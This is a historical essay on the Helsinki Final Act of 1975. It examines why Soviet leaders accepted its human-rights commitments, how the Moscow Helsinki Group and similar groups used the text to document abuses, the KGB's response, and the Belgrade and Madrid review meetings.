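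Gromyko complained about the tactic when Nixon came to Moscow at the end of June. He said nobody had defined the results that would justify a summit, so anyone could use any result as a pretext for refusing one. His description was fair, and the vagueness helped the West because it could keep asking for more. Korniyenko told Hartman that his delegation in Geneva hesitated to make concessions on the humanitarian basket because it feared the other side would keep pushing for more.

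In a speech in Budapest in March 1975, Brezhnev called Western assurances that the conference would end "this year" too fuzzy and said he had asked the leaders of the United States, West Germany, France, Britain and Italy to agree to a summit on 30 June. To press Ford, who wanted him to visit the United States that summer, he had let the Americans know that he would rather not come until the conference was over. But the deadline was also putting pressure on the Soviet side. In the same speech, Brezhnev disclosed that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had just decided to be more flexible about military exercises, which he described as the main problem up to the last moment. The leaders met on 30 July, a month later than he had asked.

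Brezhnev was in a hurry, partly because the next party congress was due at the end of 1975 or early in 1976 and a conference of Europe's Communist parties was waiting for the CSCE to finish. He was also unwell. He told his allies in Budapest that he was merely tired, but during that year Chernyaev wondered more than once whether Brezhnev was about to retire. Dobrynin later recalled that Brezhnev looked forward to the publicity he would gain at home when the public learned that the frontiers it had sacrificed so much for were finally settled. Because he wanted this and might not have long to get it, he was in a poor position to outwait thirty-four other governments.

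### How a package can pass when its parts would fail

Issue linkage means negotiating two issues together so that a party's loss on one is offset by its gain on the other. It is most useful when each issue, negotiated alone, would leave a party with a veto worse off. Under the CSCE's consensus rule, every participating state had a veto.

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what anything was worth in 1975. Suppose the frontier text is worth +6 to the East and −2 to the West, so the West would veto it. The rights text is worth +4 to the West. The East would lose 10 from it, but only if it takes effect, meaning that citizens or foreign governments manage to use it against the regimes that signed it. If the Eastern leaders put the chance of that at 30 per cent, their expected loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3. They would still veto the rights text if it came up alone,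 since it offers them nothing.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier text | +6 | −2 |
| Rights text, with a 30% chance of taking effect | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +2 |

Both sides gain from the package, so both sign it.

The East gains 6 from the frontier text and loses 10 if the rights text takes effect. If *p* is the chance that it does, the East's expected gain from the package is 6 − 10*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is 60 per cent. An Eastern government that puts the chance at 60 per cent or more has no reason to sign, even if it values the frontier text as much as before.

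This helps explain much of the bargaining in Geneva. Every safeguard the Soviet delegates got into the text lowered their estimate of *p*, and every firm commitment the West added raised it. The West could have asked for too much, because Moscow would have refused a rights text that it was convinced would work.

The example gives the West its 4 points whether or not the promises take effect. One reason to do so is that Sonnenfeldt and Hartman judged success by what governments could portray to their voters, and a government can show its parliament a text on the day of signing. If the West cared only about results, its gain would be 4*p* − 2, and it would sign only if it thought the promises had a better than even chance of success. Two sides that agreed about the odds could then reach a deal only if they put the chance of success between 50 and 60 per cent. They would have far more room for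 a deal if the West expected the promises to work and the East expected them to fail.

The arithmetic leaves out several complications. "The East" was seven governments with different worries, and Romania wanted principles it could invoke against Moscow. The value of the frontier text is also debatable, because binding treaties had already recognised the frontiers. Finally, *p* is a forecast made on the day of signing. People who took no part in the negotiations can work to raise it afterwards, and a government that signed when *p* was 30 per cent can't easily withdraw if *p* later rises to 70.

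### What the Soviet documents support

One explanation of the Soviet decision is that the leaders wanted the commitments on frontiers enough to accept those on human rights. There is strong evidence that they valued the frontiers highly. Brezhnev told his allies in Budapest, including East Germany's Honecker, that it would be "a great political victory" if the highest leaders signed clear documents on relations between European states. He also told them that West German demands for "voluntary" changes of frontier really meant a wish to "gobble up Honecker". NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1975) found that, after the signing, Warsaw Pact governments treated the declaration of principles as virtual international law that served indirectly as a peace treaty. They also avoided mentioning peaceful change of frontiers in their dealings with Western countries.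 A new Soviet–East German treaty in October 1975 went further than the Final Act and called frontiers immutable as well as inviolable.

All this explains why the Soviet leaders were willing to concede something, but not why they accepted these particular human-rights commitments. In the example, it bears on the 6 but not on the 30 per cent. The other explanations are reasons for thinking the commitments would do the Soviet Union little harm.

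Soviet leaders may have accepted the pledges because they looked unenforceable. American officials encouraged that view. Hartman told Korniyenko that the job was to agree on texts that were "largely hortatory", meaning that they would urge but not oblige. Nixon advised Brezhnev not to haggle over wording that would soothe the allies, because "the language isn't going to change the fact". He recalled an old quarrel with Nikita Khrushchev about a congressional resolution on the "captive peoples" of Eastern Europe, and said the Lithuanians he had seen dancing the night before did not seem captive.

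Brezhnev was not entirely persuaded, and answered that some of the remaining points were matters of principle. He and Gromyko also complained at length about a French proposal to open a cinema in the Soviet Union under French management. The Soviets argued over the wording for two years, which suggests they thought it mattered. The Budapest record offers better evidence. Brezhnev told his allies that the joint documents he had just signed with Harold Wilson placed serious obligations on the British government and gave the socialist countries "additional political weaponry". He knew that one government could use another's signed promises against it, and he was pleased to be doing so himself. The lack of enforcement probably reassured the Soviet leaders, but they cannot have thought that it made the document harmless.

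The best-documented reason is that the principle of non-intervention seemed to cancel the human-rights pledges. Gromyko told Nixon almost exactly this on 29 June 1974. He said that the Soviet Union favoured solving humanitarian questions and had no objection to Mr Smith marrying Miss Jones, so long as the document embodied respect for national laws. Then "no country that participates in the Conference will have anything to fear". He said this thirteen months before the signing, so he was not inventing an excuse for a bargain gone wrong. Two days before that conversation, Kissinger had told Nixon that Moscow would make concessions, but only with a blanket provision about national law to cover them.

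Soviet conduct after the summit fits this too. NATO found that Eastern governments singled out the principles on frontiers, territorial integrity and non-intervention, and maintained that non-intervention governed the humanitarian basket. They wanted to implement many of the basket's provisions through further agreements, which would give them another chance to negotiate. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, wrote in September 1975 that the Final Act was not a pledge to open the doors to anti-Soviet propaganda. The National Security Archive (2006), a research institute in Washington, concludes that Brezhnev believed he had an understanding with the American administration that the Final Act meant inviolable frontiers and non-interference. He had some grounds for this belief, given what Nixon and Kissinger had told him. But he had no such understanding with the Nine or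 with the next American president, and the rule that all ten principles apply equally did not support his reading of the text.

The remaining explanation is that the leaders misjudged their own citizens. The National Security Archive judges that Brezhnev did not fully appreciate what the humanitarian provisions could do for protest movements. In Budapest he told his allies that they had "repelled" the West's "excessive and obnoxious demands" on the third basket, then went straight on to the subject of military exercises. He said nothing about Soviet or East European citizens who might quote the document to their own police. He had some reason for confidence. In October 1975 the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the Central Committee that the number of protests had fallen, mainly because of its "prophylactic" work, which meant calling people in for a warning before they did anything serious.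 That report came after the signing, so it cannot have influenced the decision, but it gives an idea of how the KGB saw the country that year.

Brezhnev apparently held all three reasons for expecting the human-rights promises to do the Soviet Union little harm: no court could enforce them, the Final Act had a clause on non-intervention, and the population was quiet. He was right that there was no court. His reading of the clauses was doubtful but not stupid, and he turned out to be wrong about the population.

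### Doubts among the Soviet leaders

Svetlana Savranskaya's introduction to *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1973* (2013) reports Central Committee discussions during the first year of the talks in which members of the leadership recognised that Western governments and dissidents inside the country could use the humanitarian basket against Soviet practice. Chernyaev's colleagues in the International Department thought it was obviously in the Soviet interest to limit the conference to security and the recognition of East Germany.

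Events in 1973 made these worries concrete. The authorities were putting two dissidents, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, on trial, and Andrei Sakharov and the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn were giving interviews that drew Western attention. The French and Italian Communist parties were following these cases closely. West European Communists were also urging Moscow to include human-rights provisions in the conference, and the International Department could hardly dismiss them as cold warriors.

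Mikhail Suslov, the Politburo's chief ideologist, and Sergei Trapeznikov, who supervised the Academy of Sciences for the Central Committee, opposed any rapprochement with the West and held that détente changed nothing in the international class struggle. By Chernyaev's account, they objected to Brezhnev's whole policy, of which the humanitarian third basket was a small part. That may have made the more specific warning about the third basket easier to ignore, because an official who gave it could sound like one more opponent of détente.

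Brezhnev overrode them. According to Savranskaya, the diary shows him with two irreconcilable aims: preserving the Soviet system intact, and co-operating with the West to prevent a world war and develop trade and investment. On the humanitarian basket, he put co-operation first.

These doubts weaken any account in which Moscow signed the Final Act without seeing the risk. The leadership had heard the correct forecast two years before the signing. It either thought that outcome less likely than it was or considered the frontiers and the summit worth the risk, and the documents do not clearly show which. They do suggest that the leadership was never fully confident. By December 1975 NATO judged that the Soviet leaders felt vulnerable to Western criticism over the humanitarian commitments, even though they had conceded very little so far. Chernyaev wrote surprisingly little about the conference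 in 1975, but after the signing he called Helsinki a "milestone in the social sense".

### The condition that Moscow refused

About six months before the summit, the same leaders had rejected another bargain that involved human rights. The Jackson–Vanik amendment to the US Trade Act of 1974 made normal trade terms and government credits conditional on a country's emigration policy. The president could waive the condition for a limited period if he had received assurances about future emigration. In January 1975 the Soviet government refused to bring its 1972 trade agreement with the United States into force on these terms.

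The amendment was also issue linkage, and on paper it offered Moscow trade benefits it badly wanted. It differed from the Final Act partly in how likely the human-rights side was to take effect. The Final Act left ministries free to refuse an application. Under the amendment, American officials and members of Congress would judge the results, and the trade benefits could stop if people could not leave. That put the probability *p* from the example close to 1, so Moscow would have had to bear nearly the full burden of the human-rights terms, and continue to bear it.

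The Soviet leaders also had reason to feel that they were being asked for a second concession in return for the same benefit. Nixon had already promised Brezhnev most-favoured-nation treatment, and in Moscow in June 1974 he was still assuring him that he would not delay it. Congress then attached a new condition to a benefit that Brezhnev thought he had secured. By contrast, he did not yet have the frontier declaration or the summit.

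The two demands also differed in form. The amendment was one country's law, directed at communist states, and accepting it would have meant publicly changing Soviet emigration policy because the American Congress demanded it. In the Final Act, thirty-five governments made the same promises to one another as equals, which allowed Brezhnev to present it at home as a success of Soviet diplomacy.

The comparison between the two cases is imperfect. Congress had also set a low ceiling on government export credits for the Soviet Union, which reduced the reward for accepting the amendment before Moscow refused it. Moscow might have accepted a more generous offer. Still, its refusal did not mean it was unwilling to discuss emigration at all. Two months later Brezhnev was in Budapest, urging his allies to help bring about the summit where he would sign the Final Act's promises on family reunification.

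## How citizens' groups used the text to monitor their governments

Less than ten months after the Helsinki Final Act was signed, eleven Soviet citizens announced that they would help their government keep its promises by reporting every breach they could find. Citizens quoted the published text to officials as the government's own promise and recorded how officials broke it. Western diplomats, journalists and émigrés carried the reports abroad, and foreign governments raised the cases with Moscow. This method required a printed text, people willing to go to prison, a way to get reports out of the country and a foreign audience. The Soviet government had already printed the text and could not control the audience, so it targeted the people involved and their ways of getting reports out.

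### The text in the newspapers

In August 1975 Soviet newspapers printed the whole Final Act, including the humanitarian basket, as its publication clause required. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a founder of the human-rights movement who later wrote its history in exile, explains in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente* (1984) that earlier human-rights agreements had appeared only in special editions with tiny print runs, and that most readers had no idea their government had any human-rights obligations. She suspects that the leaders wanted to boast about Helsinki and that the KGB thought the movement was finished. Without anyone organising it, people soon began citing the Final Act in petitions to officials who had refused them something they badly needed.

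Most experienced dissidents were unimpressed, because they thought the Final Act weaker than the Universal Declaration and the Covenants. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, disagreed. He had lost his job in Moscow after criticising Stalinism at a party meeting in 1956, and had spent fifteen years working in Armenia. In 1973 he wrote to Brezhnev, got no direct reply and was soon out of work again. He concluded that the dissidents needed intermediaries whom the Soviet leaders would have to listen to.

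Others had already looked for such intermediaries abroad. An earlier circle, the Initiative Group for the Defence of Human Rights, appealed to the United Nations from its first document onward, but Alexeyeva reports that it never received an answer. The group had people willing to sign and a way of getting letters out, but no reader with a reason to reply. Orlov thought the Final Act gave thirty-four other governments such a reason, since it made respect for human rights part of keeping the peace between the signatories. Governments could then ask each other about prisoners as well as military exercises.

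### The Moscow Helsinki Group

On 12 May 1976, at a press conference that Andrei Sakharov had called, Orlov announced the formation of the "Group to Assist the Implementation of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR", which became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. The Chronicle of Current Events, an underground journal that dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand, printed the group's declaration (*Moscow Helsinki Group*, 1976). The members would monitor compliance with Principle VII and the humanitarian basket. They would accept written complaints from Soviet citizens, forward shortened versions to the heads of all the signatory states, and keep the signed originals. In the worst cases, such as forced psychiatric treatment or the removal of children from religious parents, they would ask for an international commission to come and investigate.

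The founders had different causes. Elena Bonner was Sakharov's wife, Pyotr Grigorenko was a former Soviet general, and Alexander Ginzburg distributed money to political prisoners. Anatoly Shcharansky and Vitaly Rubin came from the movement for Jewish emigration to Israel, whose members had not previously joined an independent group of this kind. Anatoly Marchenko signed from exile in Siberia. Malva Landa joined but recorded a reservation. The declaration invited citizens of other signatory countries to form similar groups, and she thought it ignored how much their situation would differ from that of a group in Moscow.

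Three days later, on 15 May, KGB officers detained Orlov in the street and read him an official warning. The news agency TASS announced abroad that he had founded an "Organization for Checking the Observance by the Soviet Union" of the Final Act. Sakharov and the physicist Valentin Turchin pointed out that this was not the group's name. They thought TASS was attacking the group indirectly because a direct attack would be embarrassing. The members had chosen the word "assist" in the group's name to show that they were loyal and would co-operate with authorities who took their obligations seriously. The word also made it awkward to arrest them, because they were helping to carry out an agreement that the Soviet leader had signed.

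The group's first document, dated 18 May, concerned Mustafa Dzhemilev, a campaigner for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from Crimea in 1944. The group said Dzhemilev's latest sentence violated the principles on human rights and self-determination. Anticipating the reply that this was an internal affair, it argued that non-intervention protected a state's laws and customs, not "lawlessness disguised by falsification". But Principle VI, on non-intervention, contains no such exception. Robertson's argument, which rests on the obligations a state has accepted, is stronger.

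### Seven schoolboys in Vilnius

The Moscow Helsinki Group issued five documents in its first two and a half months, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Helsinki Group Output, August 1976 (41.8)* (1976). By April 1981 it had reached document number 164. *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981) describes the group's methods. The Helsinki Commission, an American government body, compiled the survey from material that Alexeyeva supplied.

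The easiest cases came with official paperwork. The group had the court judgments for Document 5, which covered Baptists who had lost their parental rights for teaching their children religion. Its report on prison conditions used unpublished rules on rations, which former prisoners had pieced together from the administration's replies to their complaints. In another case, five Jewish families had asked to leave their collective farm at Ilinka. The farm's meeting let none of them speak and voted 86 to 17 to keep them there.

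Cases that began with an official's telephone call were much harder to prove. In Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, a school had expelled seven boys from their final year. The group heard that the real reason was that they went to church and visited Viktoras Petkus, a well-known Catholic activist. Alexeyeva found the expulsions suspicious because secondary education was compulsory and schools rarely expelled even pupils who had stopped attending. She travelled to Lithuania and went with the poet Tomas Venclova to see the republic's minister of education.

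Alexeyeva introduced herself as a member of the Moscow group. The minister evidently had not heard of it, and he talked to her. He said that the boys had behaved like hooligans and that everything had been done lawfully. If so, the school's teaching council must have voted on the expulsions and kept a record. Alexeyeva and Venclova went to the school and asked to see it. An administrator told them that the secretary had taken it home to copy, although a month had passed since the expulsions. He called in four teachers, who gave confused and contradictory explanations.

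The visitors then learned from the boys and their classmates that a KGB lieutenant and a police captain had questioned the seven about church, Vatican Radio and their visits to Petkus. The captain swore at them, while the lieutenant was polite. Both threatened to keep them out of higher education unless they gave incriminating evidence against Petkus, and one boy was told he would be sent to a labour camp for juveniles. The boys refused. After the summer holidays they learned that the school had expelled them, but neither they nor their parents ever saw the council's decision.

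Document 15 concluded only that there was reason to think the KGB had ordered the expulsions, which is about as far as the evidence went. The whole account of the investigation comes from Alexeyeva, and it would be better to have the minister's version too, but she checked the official explanation at each point where a record should have existed. In July 1978 a court sentenced Petkus to three years in prison, seven in a labour camp and five in exile.

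Some reports were less thorough. When a prisoner said that guards had beaten him, or an emigration office refused an application orally, the group often had only the complainant's word. The members knew this was a weakness, and in August 1980 they were still asking for an international commission to verify their findings.

### Getting the reports abroad

At first the group sent 35 typed copies of each document by registered mail, one to Brezhnev's office and the others to the foreign embassies in Moscow. Brezhnev's office returned receipts for all six documents sent this way, but none of the embassies' copies arrived. After that the members relied on Western correspondents and on people who could reach the ambassadors.

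Détente, which Moscow wanted for the trade and credits it brought, had made such people easier to find. Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, recalls in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* that the Soviet authorities had cautiously allowed more student exchanges and eased conditions somewhat for American journalists. Young Western diplomats and scholars got to know dissidents as their predecessors could not. American embassies in the region began assigning a diplomat to keep in touch with independent thinkers.

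Foreign radio stations also broadcast the reports' contents back into the Soviet Union in Russian. Alexeyeva credits these broadcasts with telling millions of people that the state was taking children from Baptist and Adventist families. Listeners then brought their own complaints to Moscow. Most of these "messengers" were workers, peasants or minor officials, and some had travelled a long way. Ivan Kareysha, a farm worker, came from a village in Belorussia because his collective farm had expelled him for complaining about the local authorities. The Meskhi, a Muslim people whom Stalin had deported from Georgia, sent lists signed by 1,100 heads of household. Without foreign radio, the group would have remained a circle of Moscow intellectuals who wrote mainly about their friends.

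The KGB knew about this route. In *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation* (1976), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the Central Committee that Orlov had spoken to Richard Combs, a first secretary at the American embassy. Orlov wanted Washington to recognise the group officially and to use its information at the Belgrade meeting. Andropov presented this as evidence of subversion, although the group had announced on its first day that it intended to inform foreign governments. He also reported that Orlov had said the group was not seeking support among the Soviet people. If he quoted Orlov correctly, the group depended on its foreign readers even more than its declaration suggested.

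### Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia

Activists inside the Soviet Union were the first to answer the Moscow group's appeal for similar groups. They announced a Ukrainian group on 9 November 1976, a Lithuanian one on 1 December, a Georgian one on 14 January 1977 and an Armenian one on 1 April. These groups were separate from the Moscow group, and most of their members came from national movements. The Ukrainian group wrote mainly about the unequal position of Ukraine and its people within the Soviet Union.

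This made them more dangerous to the state. Declassified records show that in June 1977 staff of the American National Security Council reported that government experts saw a "hidden bombshell" in the human-rights debate (National Security Archive, 2014). The experts believed that nationalist movements in the Soviet Union regarded human-rights work as the first step towards autonomy. Similarly, Andropov secretly accused the writer Mykola Rudenko, who led the Ukrainian group, of seeking secession.

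The Ukrainians also lacked a way to get their reports abroad. Almost no Western reporters worked in Kiev, and there were no diplomats there who could accept them. On the group's first day, attackers struck Rudenko's flat and wounded another member, Oksana Meshko. The Moscow group offered to pass the Ukrainians' information to correspondents and embassies, and mentioned repression in Ukraine in more than thirty of its documents. The Moscow group received much less news from Georgia and Armenia, and could report only on the arrests of the monitors there.

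### Charter 77

On 1 January 1977 a group of Czechs and Slovaks issued a declaration called Charter 77. Its first spokesmen were the playwright Václav Havel, the philosopher Jan Patočka and Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister during the reforms of 1968. The signatories did not call themselves a Helsinki group, and they relied on the two UN human-rights Covenants at least as much as on the Final Act. They began by noting that the Covenants had appeared in Czechoslovakia's official collection of laws in October 1976, and that the government had confirmed them at Helsinki. They then compared each right with what happened to people who tried to use it.

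The Covenants, as treaties, gave the Charter 77 signatories a firmer legal basis than the Moscow group had in the Final Act. Otherwise, the two groups used the same method and met the same official response. Patočka died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. The Moscow group's statement on the Charter appears in English in the Helsinki Commission's *Reports of Helsinki Accord Monitors in the Soviet Union* (1978). In November 1988, members of Charter 77 helped found a Czechoslovak Helsinki Committee, with Hájek as its first chairman.

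In Poland, intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee in September 1976. Alexeyeva counts it with Charter 77 among the groups that based their arguments on their country's constitution and the international agreements their government had signed.

### Millicent Fenwick and the US Helsinki Commission

Shortly after the summit, Millicent Fenwick, a Republican from New Jersey, visited Moscow with a delegation from the American Congress. She met Orlov, Turchin and Veniamin Levich, a scientist the authorities had barred from emigrating, and asked them what they thought of the Final Act. On her return she introduced a bill to create a commission to monitor compliance with it. Her meeting with Orlov is a likelier origin for the commission than the Moscow group's appeal, which the National Security Archive credits with persuading her, because the group was only a few weeks old when Congress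 created the commission in June 1976.

Kissinger's State Department objected to the creation of the Helsinki Commission. According to the Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2024), the department neither wanted Congress to have a stronger role in foreign policy nor wanted human rights to count for more in relations with Moscow. Congress created the Commission anyway, with six senators, six representatives and one member each from the State, Defense and Commerce Departments. Its staff translated the Moscow group's documents, which the Soviet post office had declined to deliver, and sent them to the other signatory governments.

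Helsinki Watch, a private committee in New York under the publisher Robert Bernstein, followed in 1978 and later grew into Human Rights Watch. It issued joint declarations with the Moscow group calling for an amnesty for political prisoners, and translated the group's appeal to the Madrid meeting of 1980. As a private committee, it could campaign for Soviet dissidents when the American government was preoccupied with arms control. In November 1982, eight such committees from Western Europe and North America formed the International Helsinki Federation. The Moscow group's founders had asked for an international committee in their first declaration, but their own group had ceased to exist by the time the federation was formed.

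### Restraint, then arrests

Five months before Orlov's press conference, the KGB was already worried about people like him. The French and Italian Communist parties had criticised the Soviet treatment of dissenters, and in *Chairman of the KGB Yuri Andropov’s memorandum to the Politburo*, Andropov (1975) explained why their advice was unacceptable. He reported that the courts had convicted 1,583 people between 1967 and 1975 under the two articles of the criminal code that covered political speech. From 1971 to 1974 alone, the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic" warning talks. On yearly averages, that is roughly ninety warnings for every conviction. Andropov wanted to keep using both, and he promised that the KGB would not let dissidents conduct anti-Soviet activity even "from the legal positions", the kind of position Orlov's group later took.

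Yet the KGB did not arrest any of the group's members until February 1977. The National Security Archive finds that arrests were unusually low in 1975 and 1976, and attributes this to concern about détente and the West European Communist parties. Alexeyeva reached the same conclusion without access to the secret papers. She thought the leaders understood that persecuting such a group would grossly violate an agreement they had placed great hopes in.

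The authorities showed restraint only in making arrests. They disconnected almost all the members' telephones. A *Special Notice* of December 1976 reported that KGB officers had told Malva Landa's son he might lose his job if she did not stop her work in the group (Alexeyeva, Korchak and colleagues, 1976).

That winter the policy changed. Investigators searched the homes of three members in Moscow and five people in Ukraine. In the KGB's *About measures to end the hostile activity*, dated 5 January 1977, Andropov and Roman Rudenko, the prosecutor general, told the Central Committee that the groups were inflicting "serious political damage" on the state. They reported finding weapons, foreign currency and pornography in some of the flats. Three days later a bomb killed several people in the Moscow metro, and officials spread the story that dissidents had planted it. The Moscow group called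 a press conference and handed out a statement, also signed by the Ukrainian group and several others, that dissidents rejected all violence.

On 20 January the same two officials proposed a different treatment for each of four leading monitors. Andropov and Rudenko (1977), in *On Measures for the Curtailment of the Criminal Activities*, recommended arresting Ginzburg and the Ukrainian Rudenko, and trying the latter in Donetsk rather than Kiev. They wanted to prosecute Orlov on a lesser charge and leave him at liberty unless his actions compelled them to arrest him. They proposed to let Venclova make the visit to the United States he had applied for, then decide his future based on his behavior there. The Bukovsky Archive, an online collection of Soviet documents, dates the Central Committee Secretariat's resolution to 25 January.

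The Western attention that had protected the group in 1976 had become an argument for arresting its members. The two officials expected controversy in the West and protests from some Communist parties, but they wrote that warnings had stopped working because the dissidents were sure that Western support made them untouchable. They added that this confidence was setting a dangerous example. They hoped that firmness would also have an effect in Czechoslovakia, where Charter 77 was less than three weeks old, and in Poland. Jimmy Carter took office on the day of the proposal, so it was not a response to anything he had done as president.

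In these papers, the officials called the material slanderous and described the damage it did to the Soviet reputation for keeping agreements, but they never examined the facts of a particular report.

### Protests and trials

The KGB arrested Ginzburg and Orlov in February 1977 and Shcharansky in March, before the Belgrade meeting began. Alexeyeva went into exile. Foreign governments that had been receiving reports about Baptists and Crimean Tatars now had to decide how to respond to the treatment of the people who wrote them.

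The Carter administration raised Ginzburg's arrest almost immediately. On 18 February the Politburo instructed Ambassador Dobrynin to express "bewilderment" and say that human rights were an internal matter. In May 1978 a Moscow court gave Orlov the maximum sentence, seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The judge kept interrupting him and did not let him call witnesses. According to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the prosecution never mentioned that he had led a Helsinki group. The State Department said it "strongly deplores" the verdict because Orlov was being punished for monitoring compliance with the Final Act.

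In July 1978 Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, condemned the trials of Ginzburg and Shcharansky and asked several officials to cancel trips to the Soviet Union, but he continued negotiating on strategic arms. Some of Carter's staff thought this was weak. Joyce Starr, who followed the cases in the White House, complained that the administration had never told Moscow exactly what it expected. Her colleague Joe Aragon wrote that the dissidents were, if anything, more isolated than before Carter took office. These memoranda, which the National Security Archive published with the CIA's reports, suggest that foreign governments were good at making the cases famous but, in the 1970s, seldom got anyone released. Ginzburg was an exception, leaving in a prisoner exchange in April 1979.

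The charges often had nothing to do with Helsinki. A court exiled Vladimir Slepak for "malicious hooliganism". Ukrainian courts convicted group members of possessing narcotics, owning a hunting knife and attempted rape. The Press' *Soviets stifle groups checking pact* (1977) reported that in May 1977 Landa was awaiting trial for negligence over a fire in her flat. A foreign diplomat could easily object to a conviction for anti-Soviet agitation, but to challenge a drugs charge he had to show that the police had invented it.

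By May 1981 the US Helsinki Commission had identified 52 monitors whom the authorities had sentenced or were holding for trial, including members of allied committees on psychiatric abuse and religious freedom. At least one had a suspended sentence, and several were in exile rather than in camps.

| Group | Announced | Members on the list of May 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 12 May 1976 | 8 |
| Ukrainian | 9 November 1976 | 28, of whom 8 were sentenced before joining |
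| Lithuanian | 1 December 1976 | 5, of whom 1 was sentenced before joining |
| Georgian | 14 January 1977 | 1 |
| Armenian | 1 April 1977 | 3 |
| Allied committees | various dates | 7 |

More than half of the 52 belonged to the Ukrainian group, which had the fewest foreigners nearby and the most politically sensitive cause. Foreign attention probably gave the Moscow members some protection, though the courts had already punished Ukrainian nationalists harshly before 1975. Some people joined the Ukrainian group while they were already serving sentences.

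### The end of the Moscow group and its return

Arrests rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983, according to the National Security Archive. Détente was breaking down, so the Soviet government had less to lose by offending Western governments. In November 1979 the Moscow group observed that the police were concentrating on people who distributed information or connected activists in different places. It believed the authorities were trying to cut Moscow's links to the provinces and to the West.

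The Soviet authorities largely succeeded in suppressing the Moscow group. Of the twenty-one people who had belonged to it, only three were living freely in the city in the spring of 1981, though Bonner visited occasionally from Gorky, where she shared Sakharov's exile. In September 1982 the last members still at liberty, Bonner, the lawyer Sofya Kalistratova and the mathematician Naum Meiman, announced that the group was ending its work. Three years later the CIA judged that the KGB had "effectively repressed" open human-rights activity.

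The monitors still had an audience abroad, however. In September 1986 Ronald Reagan made his meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik conditional on the release of an American journalist and some response to a list of 25 Soviet dissidents. Gorbachev agreed to free one of the 25 before the summit, telling the Politburo, "We also have our limits." He chose Orlov, who had been arrested nine years earlier and jailed for giving information to foreigners.

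Former dissidents revived the Moscow group in 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the International Helsinki Federation met in the city the following June and heard some sixty witnesses from all fifteen Soviet republics. A psychiatric institute in Moscow refused to receive the delegation, saying that its Russian members were insane.

In 1990 the Russian republic's supreme court annulled Orlov's conviction. It ruled that his letters criticising officials for not complying with "specific points of international agreements on human rights" were not anti-Soviet agitation (National Security Archive, 2016). The court had accepted the argument he made in 1976. Historians still disagree about how much the monitors contributed to the political changes that made such a ruling possible.

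Alexeyeva returned to Russia and led the group for more than twenty years, until her death in 2018. In January 2023 a Moscow court ordered the group to close at the request of the Ministry of Justice, which complained that it was registered in Moscow but had been working in other parts of Russia.

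## How review meetings traded security talks for human-rights concessions

The Final Act contained no penalties that Western governments could impose on Moscow when they received the monitors' reports. The Soviet leaders already had the summit and the declaration on frontiers they had signed for, and nobody could take these back. But the West could still bargain over what Moscow wanted next, because each item needed the consent of every participating state. In the late 1970s Moscow chiefly wanted a European conference on military questions. Later it wanted talks on cutting armies and a human-rights conference in Moscow itself.

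Moscow also had leverage, because it could block any further meeting after the one in Belgrade. Western governments wanted the meetings to continue because they could regularly question Soviet conduct there in front of other states.

The fullest account of the bargaining up to 1990 is John Fry's history of the meetings, also called *The Helsinki Process* (1993). The US National Defense University published it, and Fry mostly takes the side of the American delegates. He is more reliable on what each side proposed than on who was to blame for deadlocks.

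### Belgrade, 1977–78

The prospect of a public review had some effect before the meeting opened. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from about 1,150 people a month in 1976 to about 1,800. Czechoslovakia settled 13 of 20 family cases the United States had raised, and announced an amnesty for people who had left the country after 1968. Fry thinks Eastern governments were hurrying to improve their records. But in the same year the KGB arrested Orlov, Ginzburg and Shcharansky, so the prospect of review did not restrain Moscow where it felt threatened.

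At preparatory talks that summer, the Soviet side wanted delegates to discuss new proposals instead of past conduct. Senator Claiborne Pell of the US Helsinki Commission called this an attempt to "escape forward". The West got the rules it wanted, in a document known as the Yellow Book. Delegates would review how states had kept their promises and could not adjourn until they had adopted a closing text and set the date of another meeting.

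The main meeting began on 4 October. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice whom President Carter had put in charge of the American delegation at the last minute, named persecuted dissidents and the governments responsible. His Soviet counterpart, Yuli Vorontsov, called this interference and at one point threatened to break up the meeting. Many European delegates also disliked Goldberg's approach. Some of their governments had been getting members of ethnic minorities out of the East, and they felt they had more to lose. Albert Sherer, who had led the American team at the preparatory talks, thought the United States could have kept to its principles without alienating its allies.

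Moscow wanted a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, another treaty meant to keep Spain out of NATO, a limit of 50,000–60,000 men on exercises, and special consultations on military security after Belgrade. NATO wanted states to announce exercises of more than 10,000 troops. Yugoslavia, Romania and Sweden suggested a working group on confidence-building measures as a compromise. The Soviet delegation showed little interest in such a narrow group, and the NATO countries refused to set up any military body without equivalent progress on human rights. The two sides could not reach a deal because the Soviet delegates would not accept a closing document that mentioned human rights at all.

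The delegates considered more than ninety proposals and adopted none. Their short document of March 1978 recorded that they had met and disagreed, and that they would meet again in Madrid in 1980. Rudolf Bindschedler, the head of the Swiss delegation, rated the meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

Fry judges it more favorably, and one of his reasons is persuasive. When protests against interference failed to stop the criticism, the Soviet delegates sometimes attacked unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States. By doing what they said no state was entitled to do, they made it harder to deny that one signatory could ask another to account for how it treated its citizens.

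### Madrid, 1980–83

By the time delegates gathered in Madrid, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from 51,320 in 1979 to 21,471 in 1980. The Soviet delegation, expecting criticism, tried to shorten the review of past conduct. The preparatory talks ran so late that the negotiators stopped the conference clock just before midnight on 10 November. The Spanish hosts opened the meeting late the next evening without an agenda.

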